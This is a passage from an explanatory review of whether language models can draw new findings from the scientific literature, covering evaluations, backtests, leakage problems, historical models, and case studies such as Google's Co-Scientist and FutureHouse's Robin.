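| Be novel | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Be novel | Retrieved papers | 61% | 16% |

Retrieval helped a great deal with novel theories but hardly at all with safe ones. Part of the advantage may come from newer information, since the model's own knowledge ended in June 2024, a year before the newest papers it could retrieve. Retrieval also produced more varied theories. When the researchers repeated a question, the model working from memory soon began to repeat theories.

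One way to rank the theories is to ask the model how likely each is to be true, which worked fairly well for the safe ones. For the novel theories, its average estimate was 76% with retrieved papers and 67% from memory, well above the 61% and 34% in the table. Some of that gap may close, since at least 84% of the novel laws had not been tested at all. For now, a model's confidence seems least useful for novel theories, even though those are the ones a scientist would most want it for.

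### A test in a field where experts disagree

Papers in many fields make conflicting claims, and a useful synthesis has to handle that. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a good test. The copper-based family, called cuprates, works at temperatures up to about −140 °C, unusually warm for a superconductor, and physicists have argued for four decades about why.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and several universities, tested six systems on 67 questions that a panel of 12 experts wrote about cuprates. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini searched the web, while Google's NotebookLM and a custom-built system worked from a curated collection of 1,726 experimental papers. Experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

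*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) reports that NotebookLM, which used curated sources, did best on balance, completeness and evidence. The web-based systems often cited unsuitable sources and sometimes presented speculation without caveats. The researchers concluded that curated sources improve the answers, which is probably true, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The researchers had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the main competing views, which would help with balance whatever the sources. Gemini, which searched the web, was also among the top three for balance and completeness.

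In one question, the systems had to give the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of state at absolute zero that might explain some of their odd behaviour. The experts expected ten kinds of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. Some of the papers the systems missed were in the curated collection but did not contain the phrase "quantum critical point", so the systems did not connect them with the question. This is a serious weakness for literature-based discovery, because the most valuable paper is often one whose authors did not know it was relevant.

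Systems also cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some cuprates but didn't mention later papers in the same collection that revised the conclusion. All six systems date from late 2024, and some of the experts had noticed improvements in newer models by the time they wrote up the results.

Only 765 of the 1,726 papers in the collection were freely available, and the researchers had to get the other 961 from publishers. OpenScholar and Theorizer both rely on open-access papers, so in a field like this one they would miss more than half of the experimental literature.

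Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, to map opinion across the whole field of superconductivity. The model scored how strongly each abstract in the most-cited tenth of nearly 180,000 papers supported each of nine competing explanations, and 5,446 papers supported at least one. The map fits the known history, in which an explanation based on vibrations in the material dominated until cuprate superconductors were discovered in the 1980s, and several rivals then gained ground.

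The scores barely changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, and changed somewhat more when they switched models. This suggests the method is consistent, but it could still be wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpreted it, or tell whether a citation is approving or critical. The map could help a newcomer understand the dispute, but it cannot settle it, because a popular explanation may be false.

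### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a system compared every finding with every other instead of starting from a question. Each of *n* findings can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts, holds more than 39 million, according to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *Searching for relevance in a sea of 39 million scientific papers*. If each abstract counts as one finding, that makes about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs. SKiM-GPT cost about five cents per abstract, but even at one cent per pair, checking them all would cost about $7.6 trillion.

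Cost might fall, but a deeper problem is that when true links are rare, even a good filter can pass mostly false ones. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one pair in 10,000 is a true new link, and that a filter passes 90% of true links and only 1% of false ones. A million pairs would then contain 100 true links and 999,900 false ones. The filter would pass 90 true links and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its output would be right.

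The table shows what happens to the same million pairs when one assumption changes at a time. All of the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | True links passed | False links passed | Share of output that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Filter catches every true link | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Filter passes only 0.01% of false links | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| One pair in 100 is true to begin with | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

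When false links far outnumber true ones, catching the last few true links barely raises the share of proposed links that are true. Letting through a hundredth as many false links raises it much more, and so does starting with a pool in which true links are a hundred times more common, which a well-chosen question can provide. The starting pools differed between SKiM-GPT and Preiss, which is a good reason not to compare SKiM-GPT's 16 correct links out of 20 with Preiss's 0.45%. The 20 were the strongest results of a statistical search on a heavily studied disease, while Preiss counted every candidate that the ABC rule produced.

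Another option is to use two filters in a row. If each passes 1% of false links and their mistakes are independent, together they pass 0.01%. They keep only 81 of the 100 true links, and about 45% of the links that pass both filters are true. But two language models trained on much the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second removes far fewer false links than this calculation assumes.

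Even the 47% filter would be useless on the whole database, because it would return about 144 billion links, more than half of them false. Assuming that one pair in 10,000 is true is also surely too generous for pairs drawn at random, since it would mean that PubMed contains 76 billion undiscovered links. If fewer pairs are true, the filter would have to be even better.

### Faults that come from the papers

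The calculation so far has assumed that the papers are right. If two findings each have an independent 80% chance of being correct, the chance that both are correct is 64%. With three findings, it falls to 51%. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why a conclusion that depends on a long chain of findings can be unreliable even when each finding is probably correct.

Results that nobody has replicated are a particular problem for a system that looks for connections between findings. The system can combine a false finding with every other finding in the database, and a surprising one may produce especially interesting hypotheses. Checking a connection against its source does not catch the error, because the source does contain the false claim.

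Freeman and colleagues tested whether SKiM-GPT relied on the abstracts it received or on the model's memory by giving it fake abstracts about 20 approved breast cancer drugs. Without any abstracts, the model strongly supported the statement that the drugs help patients. When the fake abstracts reported that the drugs did not work, SKiM-GPT strongly supported that conclusion instead. The researchers considered this a success because they had designed the system to follow its sources. But it also means that the system will follow a source that is wrong, even when the model's memory would have corrected it.

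Missing negative results are harder to deal with because there is nothing to retrieve. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a drug that does nothing, using the usual standard by which one such test in 20 will appear to succeed by chance. If only the one laboratory with a positive result publishes, a synthesis system will find one study in favour and none against. Freeman and colleagues note that unpublished results like these could skew SKiM-GPT's scores, especially when it has few abstracts to evaluate. A promising new connection will often have few abstracts.

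The same bias can inflate a system's test results. Jansen and colleagues counted Theorizer's predictions as wrong only if a later paper contradicted them, and they note that researchers often don't report negative results. The 90% and 61% in their backtest may therefore be too high.

Retractions should be easier to handle, since a system can check whether a journal has withdrawn a paper. But a model trained before the retraction may retain the claim, and an old copy of the database may still contain the paper. Later papers that relied on the result may also keep repeating it. A system that counts those papers as separate evidence may treat the withdrawn claim as well supported.

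One response is to have the model judge the quality of each study. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 150 questions based on medical reviews in which experts had rejected certain studies. The model has to explain why the experts rejected a given study for a given research question. This is useful but easier than the real task, because the model is told in advance that something is wrong with the study.

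A cruder response is to favour highly cited papers. Cheng and colleagues kept only the most-cited tenth of papers, and Vasu and colleagues gave citations a 30% weight when choosing papers for their chains. This may keep out some bad work, but it also works against the purpose of literature-based discovery. Vosgerau's neglected article on magnesium would have had little chance of being selected.

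## Can models anticipate findings that were withheld from them?

Testing a new hypothesis in patients can take years, and most hypotheses never get a trial. A backtest, like the one Jansen and colleagues gave Theorizer, is quicker because the finding is already known. The researcher picks a date, gives the model only what was available before then, and checks its predictions against later papers. If a model with no information from after 1985 proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, that would be some evidence that it could make equally good proposals today.

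### How a backtest can flatter a model

The most obvious problem is leakage, where the answer was already in the training data. A current model's training data probably covered fish oil and Raynaud's many times, and telling the model to answer as if it were 1985 doesn't remove that knowledge. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after a cutoff. Search tools can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-restricted search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the question only because of the events of January 6, 2021, so its appearance in the results hinted at what happened later.

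A model that recognises a famous discovery can appear to have reasoned its way there. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model chose between two rival accounts of some evidence, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether. It picked the right one 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% of the time when neutral labels replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100% either way, because its formula identifies it. Neutral labels also lowered scores on two episodes that the researchers had constructed themselves, so familiar names probably help in other ways besides aiding recall.

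One way to check for leakage is to compare a model's results on papers from before and after the end of its training data. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI research agents did worse on the later papers, as expected if there was leakage. But the test used only 30 papers, and the later ones may have been harder.

The person who sets the test knows the answer, which can influence what they give the model. For example, giving a model papers on Raynaud's and blood viscosity would do the hardest part of Swanson's work for it. The question itself can also hint at the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that questions written from news reports can be so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them before the event. It recommends using only questions where the researcher could have verified any of the possible answers.

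Finally, a backtest usually scores a model on how well it predicts what scientists did next, which may differ from what is true. A model that proposed fish oil for Raynaud's would be scored as correct if the test only required a later paper making the same proposal, even though the trials haven't settled whether the treatment works. A correct idea that nobody has followed up would count as a failure.

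### Predicting the next materials

The best-known early backtest used Word2vec, a much simpler program than a modern language model. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts. The program represented each word as a list of 200 numbers and adjusted the lists until they were good at predicting which words appear near one another, so words used in similar contexts ended up with similar lists.

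The researchers were looking for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They took materials that had never appeared in an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term, and ranked them by how closely their numbers matched those of that word. One high-ranking compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium tended to appear near terms such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which are also common in papers about thermoelectrics. These shared terms linked the compound to thermoelectrics in much the same way as Swanson's Bs.

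For the backtest, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a separate version from scratch for each of 18 cutoff years, from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts from before the cutoff. This made leakage very unlikely. On average, the program's top 50 materials were eight times as likely as random materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as materials with a band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics need.

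Later papers reported that three of the top five picks from the 2009 version were good thermoelectrics. One of them, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium first reported in 2012, was among the best thermoelectrics known when the study came out. The other two picks contained toxic or expensive elements, and nobody had studied them.

A material counted as a success if it later appeared in an abstract alongside a thermoelectric term, even if the paper reported that it performed badly. The researchers also had a check that did not depend on what people chose to study, using existing physics calculations for thousands of the untested materials. The program's ten highest-ranked materials had an average power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance, 3.6 times that of the whole group. The rankings therefore seem to have captured something about the materials' properties as well as which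 materials scientists would choose to study.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, showed that predictions improve when a model includes who has studied what. They repeated the test with a cutoff of 2001, then built a network connecting materials and properties with the researchers who had published on them. A material scored highly for a property if random paths through the network often led from one to the other, perhaps through a researcher who had worked on both or through two co-authors. This roughly doubled the share of predictions that came true, although the new method discarded most of the text. The network also beat Word2vec when the researchers were almost left out of it, so part of the gain came from dropping vague words.

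The effect was larger for COVID-19 treatments. Within a year, 36–38% of the drugs picked by the network had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% of those picked by the text-only method. Drugs enter trials because researchers think they might work, and many of these presumably did not. Sourati and Evans acknowledge that their models succeed by predicting what people will think of. They also ran the method in reverse to find promising combinations that scientists were unlikely to try soon. This is closer to what Swanson wanted, but a backtest that checks predictions against later publications would count most of those combinations as wrong.

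Others have tried to improve the lists of numbers that represent words. Word2vec gives each word one fixed list, whereas a language model's list for a word changes with the sentence. *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* describes a team that used the changing lists to look for molecules that could carry hydrogen. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, returned to the fixed lists and examined a weakness in them. A word's numbers can shift with the mix of training texts.

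### Predicting the results of experiments

BrainBench tests whether a model can tell how a neuroscience experiment turned out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each one, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods alone. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the real one. For the models, the researchers measured how predictable each version's text was to each model and counted the more predictable version as its choice, rather than asking for an answer.

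The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. The experts reached only 66.2% on the questions where they rated their own expertise highest. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Both experts and models were right more often when they were more confident, but they found different questions hard, which suggests that combining their judgements could help.

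Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation for the models' scores. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and scores were no higher for papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have been online as drafts during training. They also trained a small model from scratch on a set of neuroscience papers that excluded the test items and all preprints, and it still beat the experts.

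Hindsight is harder to rule out. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the models were combining the results with the background and methods. But scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and they naturally mention whatever makes that result seem important. The background may therefore have given the models some hints about the result.

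*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, which makes the original score harder to interpret. It is hard to see how such a model could reason forward from an experiment's design to its outcome. More likely, models trained in either direction learn which findings tend to go with which methods and topics. That could still be useful to a scientist, but it falls short of understanding why a result should occur.

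Luo and colleagues suggested that models' tendency to blend facts, which makes them invent citations, also helps them predict something new. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers some support for this. Earlier theoretical work had linked invented facts to the share of training facts that appear only once, and in the paper's experiments, models made more discoveries when that share was higher.

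Models did much worse on later tests that required more than choosing between two abstracts. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences with 14–26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable.

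In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did well when told that an advance would happen and asked to choose which of four methods would achieve it, getting 79% right on work from after its training data ended. When it had to propose a method without being given options, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the scientists had done. When asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

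The yes-or-no result may slightly understate the models' ability, because many of the "no" questions are altered versions of real findings, and an altered version could have been confirmed by another paper that the test missed. The gap between 79% and 3.3 out of 10 is harder to dismiss. A model can often recognise a good approach among alternatives without being able to predict which approach scientists will take. Giving the models more literature from before the cutoff improved their forecasts but did not close the gap. The models did only slightly better on events from before their cutoffs, so leakage probably did not help them much.

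### Two papers in, one idea out

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests literature synthesis more directly. The researchers give a model summaries of two "parent" papers and ask it for the core insight of a later paper that builds on both. They collected 17,839 of these later papers from fields including computer science, physics, economics and quantitative biology.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, prepared the examples. It read each later paper, picked two earlier papers whose ideas the authors had combined, summarised both, and explained what the combination made possible. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the explanation as a standalone statement, which became the target. The instructions allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a combination that was not the later paper's main idea, so some targets may be closer to a design choice than to a core insight.

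Gemini 3 Pro also scored how closely each answer matched its target, on a scale from 1 to 10. A 3 or 4 means that the answer shares the target's topic but not its idea, a 5 or 6 means a partial overlap that misses at least one central part, and a 7 or 8 means a strong match. To check these scores, two doctoral students in computer science scored 60 answers by the same rules. The rank correlation between their average scores and Gemini's was 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is reasonable agreement, though the check was small.

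The general models did poorly, and a small model that the researchers trained for the task did better.

| Model | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to copy the target insights | 5.01 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 |

GIANTS-4B is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning. For each pair of parent papers, the model wrote eight answers, and training reinforced those that a judge rated closest to the target. The 10,335 training examples all came from research on language technology, but the model improved in every field tested, including mathematics and biology. On test questions whose parent papers were not in the training examples, it scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

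Practice clearly helped GIANTS-4B, but it isn't obvious whether the model got better at combining papers or learned what a target insight looks like. The prompt asked for an insight or a research direction, but the judge was told to mark down any answer that proposed a new direction. General models weren't given this rule, whereas GIANTS-4B could learn it by trial and error. That might also explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than GIANTS-4B, which is a fraction of its size.

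The students judged GIANTS-4B closer to the target than the original Qwen3-4B in about 90% of the comparisons that were not ties, and judge models from outside Google's family also ranked it first. But the students followed the same rules as the judge, so their agreement doesn't settle the question. With an average score of 5.97, a typical answer still misses something central.

Leakage is possible here too. The test papers all came out after July 1, 2023, but that date limits only the extra training that produced GIANTS-4B. Qwen3-4B and the Gemini models were trained on more recent text, which could have included some of the test papers, though any such exposure helped the Gemini models little.

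Supplying the parent papers separates synthesis from search, because a model can't fail by not finding the right papers. But the test doesn't show whether the model could have picked a promising pair out of the vast number possible, as Swanson had to. In GIANTS, a model that had read the later paper chose the pair. The tested model therefore also has the information that the two papers fit together somehow. Most pairs outside the test don't, and the right response would be to say so, but GIANTS never includes such a pair.

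The test also has only one accepted answer, although two papers can lead to many good ideas. When several later papers shared the same two parent papers, the researchers kept the insight from the most cited one. A model would therefore score badly if it proposed a different idea that was just as good, and well if it proposed a popular idea that turned out to be wrong.

### Models that stop before the answer

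Training a model only on old text should prevent later findings from leaking into its answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used such a model for a psychology experiment because a modern model playing a character from the past can still draw on later knowledge. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

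Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, comes closest to trying this with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the notes for one version, Hla used rewards to train the model to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model received the evidence and had to explain why the old physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later version scored higher.

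The prompt helped GPT-1900 a lot by supplying the observations that would overturn the physics of 1900. Physicists at the time had many unexplained observations and did not know which ones would do so. Explaining why a theory fails is also easier than inventing its replacement. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts did not fit into the physics of his time, and that making such a proposal requires a change in what counts as a possible explanation. If so, a model could be good at discoveries like Swanson's, which needed no new concepts, but unable to make one like Planck's.

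The standard base model's 22 billion training tokens also include some text from after the 1900 cutoff, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter replacement. The version that scored 0.58 appears to have started from the standard model.

Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing whether it can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, but reports no results. The developers did give it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Descriptions of events after 1930 were less predictable to the model, especially events from the 1950s and 1960s.

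They also tested whether Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, before digital computers, could learn to program from a few examples in its prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved a small share of the problems, all with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It seems to have understood that decoding reverses encoding, which is impressive for a model trained on such old text, although the prompt supplied the rest of the code.

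*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The researchers concentrated on keeping modern knowledge out. Developers of other historical models had used modern models to teach theirs to hold a conversation, which can introduce modern ideas. TypewriterLM learned from answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents. The researchers asked it and the other historical models to explain 1,744 events from before and after their training cutoffs, but did not ask it for discoveries.

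| Model | Text ends | Events before the cutoff it could explain | Events after the cutoff it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

These figures use the more generous of two marking schemes, which did not require the right year. The right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that recalls little of its training text will fail to explain most of the leaked events in it. TypewriterLM could explain only about a fifth of the events it should have known. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text may have covered about 3% of the later events. The true figure could be higher, since a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents.

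Some leaks occurred because library records often date a journal by its first issue, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. As a result, TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie's training had also included information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Rising surprise at later events doesn't prove that a model's training data contains no text from after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, reports a similar rise in an older model whose training text included one of the histories used in the test.

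For now, tests of the historical models are little guide to what current models can do, because the historical models are much weaker. TypewriterLM got 27.9% right on a set of hard school science questions, mostly with four options. That is about the same as a version of GPT-2 from 2019 and barely better than guessing. A model this weak should not be expected to discover relativity, so its failure to do so would not be evidence that a modern model would also fail.

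These models are limited by the quality of their training text as well as by their size. All of that text had to come from scanned pages, and Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions for the same amount of computing. They estimate that enough old text exists to train a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A larger model would be a fairer test of discovery, but it would also be more likely to memorize the few modern pages that were included by mistake.

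## Have models drawn new conclusions from the literature that proved right?

A backtest can only show that a model would have found something that people have already found. For several years, models seemed not to have discovered anything themselves. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked why systems that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Swanson did something very close to this with fish oil, without having memorised the medical literature.

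### Why had the models found nothing?

Patel's guest was Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Amodei thought the models of 2023 weren't skilled enough yet. He said that discovery in biology depends on knowing a great many things, and that the models had this knowledge but could not quite put it together. In later tests, newer models did much better on two-hop questions, which fits his explanation. But a two-hop question specifies which facts to combine, so this can only be part of the explanation.

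Another early answer was that nobody had asked models for new connections. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeats a 2023 quip that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By early 2025, when the post appeared, the blogger was less sure. Researchers have since built systems to ask, and some of the answers have been good. But these systems have not produced the many cures one would expect if asking were all that was missing.

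Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *LLM Daydreaming* that models lack something like a wandering mind. People keep thinking when they have nothing to do, and occasionally a connection between two unrelated things comes to them. A language model computes only when prompted, and its parameters do not change afterwards, so it cannot build on an earlier idea unless someone puts that idea back in its input.

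Branwen proposes a loop to make up for this. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts, and a model looks for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Anything that scores well goes into the store, where the program can later pair it with other items. The loop needs to consider only pairs, because it can reach a combination of three facts by joining two of them first. It would miss a combination in which no two of the facts look interesting together, but Branwen suspects such cases are too rare to matter.

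Nearly all random pairs are useless, so the loop would be expensive. Branwen guesses, based on how much background thinking people seem to do, that it could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight. Searching the whole literature would probably cost even more, since PubMed contains hundreds of trillions of pairs. A program could save money by choosing pairs close to the user's interests, but Branwen points out that the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones.

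The second model, which acts as the critic, is the other weak point. Branwen assumes that it is easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, which is often true. But the model behind Theorizer was overconfident about its novel theories, and a critic with the same fault would let bad ideas into the store, where they would combine with others.

No well-known discovery has come from a loop that picks random pairs. The most successful systems also generate and criticise ideas repeatedly, but they start from a question that a scientist has chosen. Their results suggest that Branwen is right about the value of more thinking, but provide little evidence on whether that thinking should start from random pairs.

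Models may also have helped with discoveries without anyone mentioning it. A biologist who gets a useful hint from a chatbot might not think it worth reporting, or might be embarrassed to. This is hard to rule out for 2023, but it explains much less now, because the companies that build the models publicise every success they can find, occasionally including one that turns out not to be real.

Publicity of that kind is a good reason to examine the cases closely. A claimed discovery may already have been published, or people, rather than the model, may have done most of the choosing. It may also have passed no test, or only an easy one.

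### Drugs that work in a dish

Google's Co-Scientist has produced several of the best-known cases. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a team of agents, each a Gemini model with its own instructions and tools. A scientist enters a research goal. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists, and another reviews them. A third compares the hypotheses in pairs, as in a tournament, and a fourth rewrites them to fix their weaknesses. The cycle repeats. When the researchers let the reviewing agent search the web, the system stopped producing ideas that seemed new only because they were implausible.

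The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist ran. But the judge was also a language model, so the rise mostly shows that the system rated its own later ideas above its earlier ones.

The experts who had set 11 of the goals were less impressed. They ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would have given an average of 2.5, so with only 11 goals, Co-Scientist barely had a lead.

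The laboratory results are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Experts chose some of its suggestions to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Several drugs killed the cells at doses that patients could plausibly take, and some worked better in combination.

Nature Asia notes that treatments like these would still have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the modest claim that, with guidance from experts, the system generated candidates that cell tests then supported. That seems about right. Many drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so to judge how impressive the result is, one would also need to know how often drugs chosen by the same experts without Co-Scientist do so. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science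 assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses "largely straightforward", because they are mostly proposals that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

A project on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, compared Co-Scientist with a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate.

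This contrast comes from only five drugs. If the two successful drugs had been distributed among the five at random, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz's team had also narrowed the search by asking specifically about epigenomic mechanisms, which are chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence.

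The idea may also not have been new. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in 2025 that Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, considered all the drugs well-established treatments for reducing scarring. If O'Reilly is right, Co-Scientist was useful because it chose drugs better than an expert did, but it did this largely by finding what others had already reported.

### An answer that only one laboratory knew

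The most famous Co-Scientist result was a backtest, and a better one than most because the answer was not yet public. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. These pieces travel inside virus-like shells. The shells lack the tails they need to enter a cell, yet the same pieces turn up in many species of bacteria. The group found that the shells pick up tails from a variety of viruses, and that the tail determines which species they can enter.

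Penadés gave Co-Scientist the puzzle. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched his group's result. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

It seems unlikely that the answer had leaked. The group had submitted a manuscript, but it was not public, according to thinkmicrobe's *ay ay ay ai*, a microbiology newsletter post. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the researchers were holding the result back because of a pending patent.

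However, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) chose the question because they knew it had a good answer. Finding out whether a new hypothesis is right can take decades, they explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, so they used one that had already taken years to resolve. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms that the group designed the question around its own unpublished experiments. Co-Scientist was therefore given a well-posed question and did not have to work out which one to ask, which can be a large part of a scientist's job.

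The comparison between two days and a decade is also misleading, because much of the decade went into experiments. Penadés would still have needed those to learn that the first hypothesis on the list was better than the other four. Google DeepMind suggests that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years, and it might have saved some.

The main dispute is over how much had already been published. Le Page reported that the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take their tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had been given this paper. The researchers then thought the shells could use only tails made inside the same cell. They later discovered that the shells also pick up tails released by other cells, including those of other species, which explains how the DNA spreads. *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for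 the human gut microbiome*, an earlier review, describes how related pieces of DNA can use several different viruses as helpers. So Co-Scientist had to go one step beyond the published work. The researchers' assumption that tails had to come from the same cell may even have made that step harder for them than for Co-Scientist.

Penadés told Le Page that everything had been published, but "in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. This is a good description of latent knowledge. Co-Scientist's idea was not entirely new, but the model joined the pieces correctly.

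This test covered only one question, and people hear about such tests mainly when they go well. Penadés has said that the other four hypotheses all made sense and that his group had never thought of one of them, which it is now investigating. If that hypothesis proves right, it will be a stronger case than the one that made the news, because nobody knew the answer in advance.

### Robin and the ageing eye

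FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that also interprets the results of experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, point out that new uses for old drugs often go unnoticed in the literature for years. By 2010, for example, researchers understood well how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on cells. That action also protects hearing, but researchers discovered this only ten years later, through a mass screening of drugs.

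The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. A language model compared the mechanisms in pairs, and the top-ranked one involved a layer of cells at the back of the eye that clears away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and listed 30 existing drugs that might help these cells clear more debris.

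The researchers tested the top five drugs, and one worked. It was Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor, which is a type of drug that affects the cell's internal scaffolding. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

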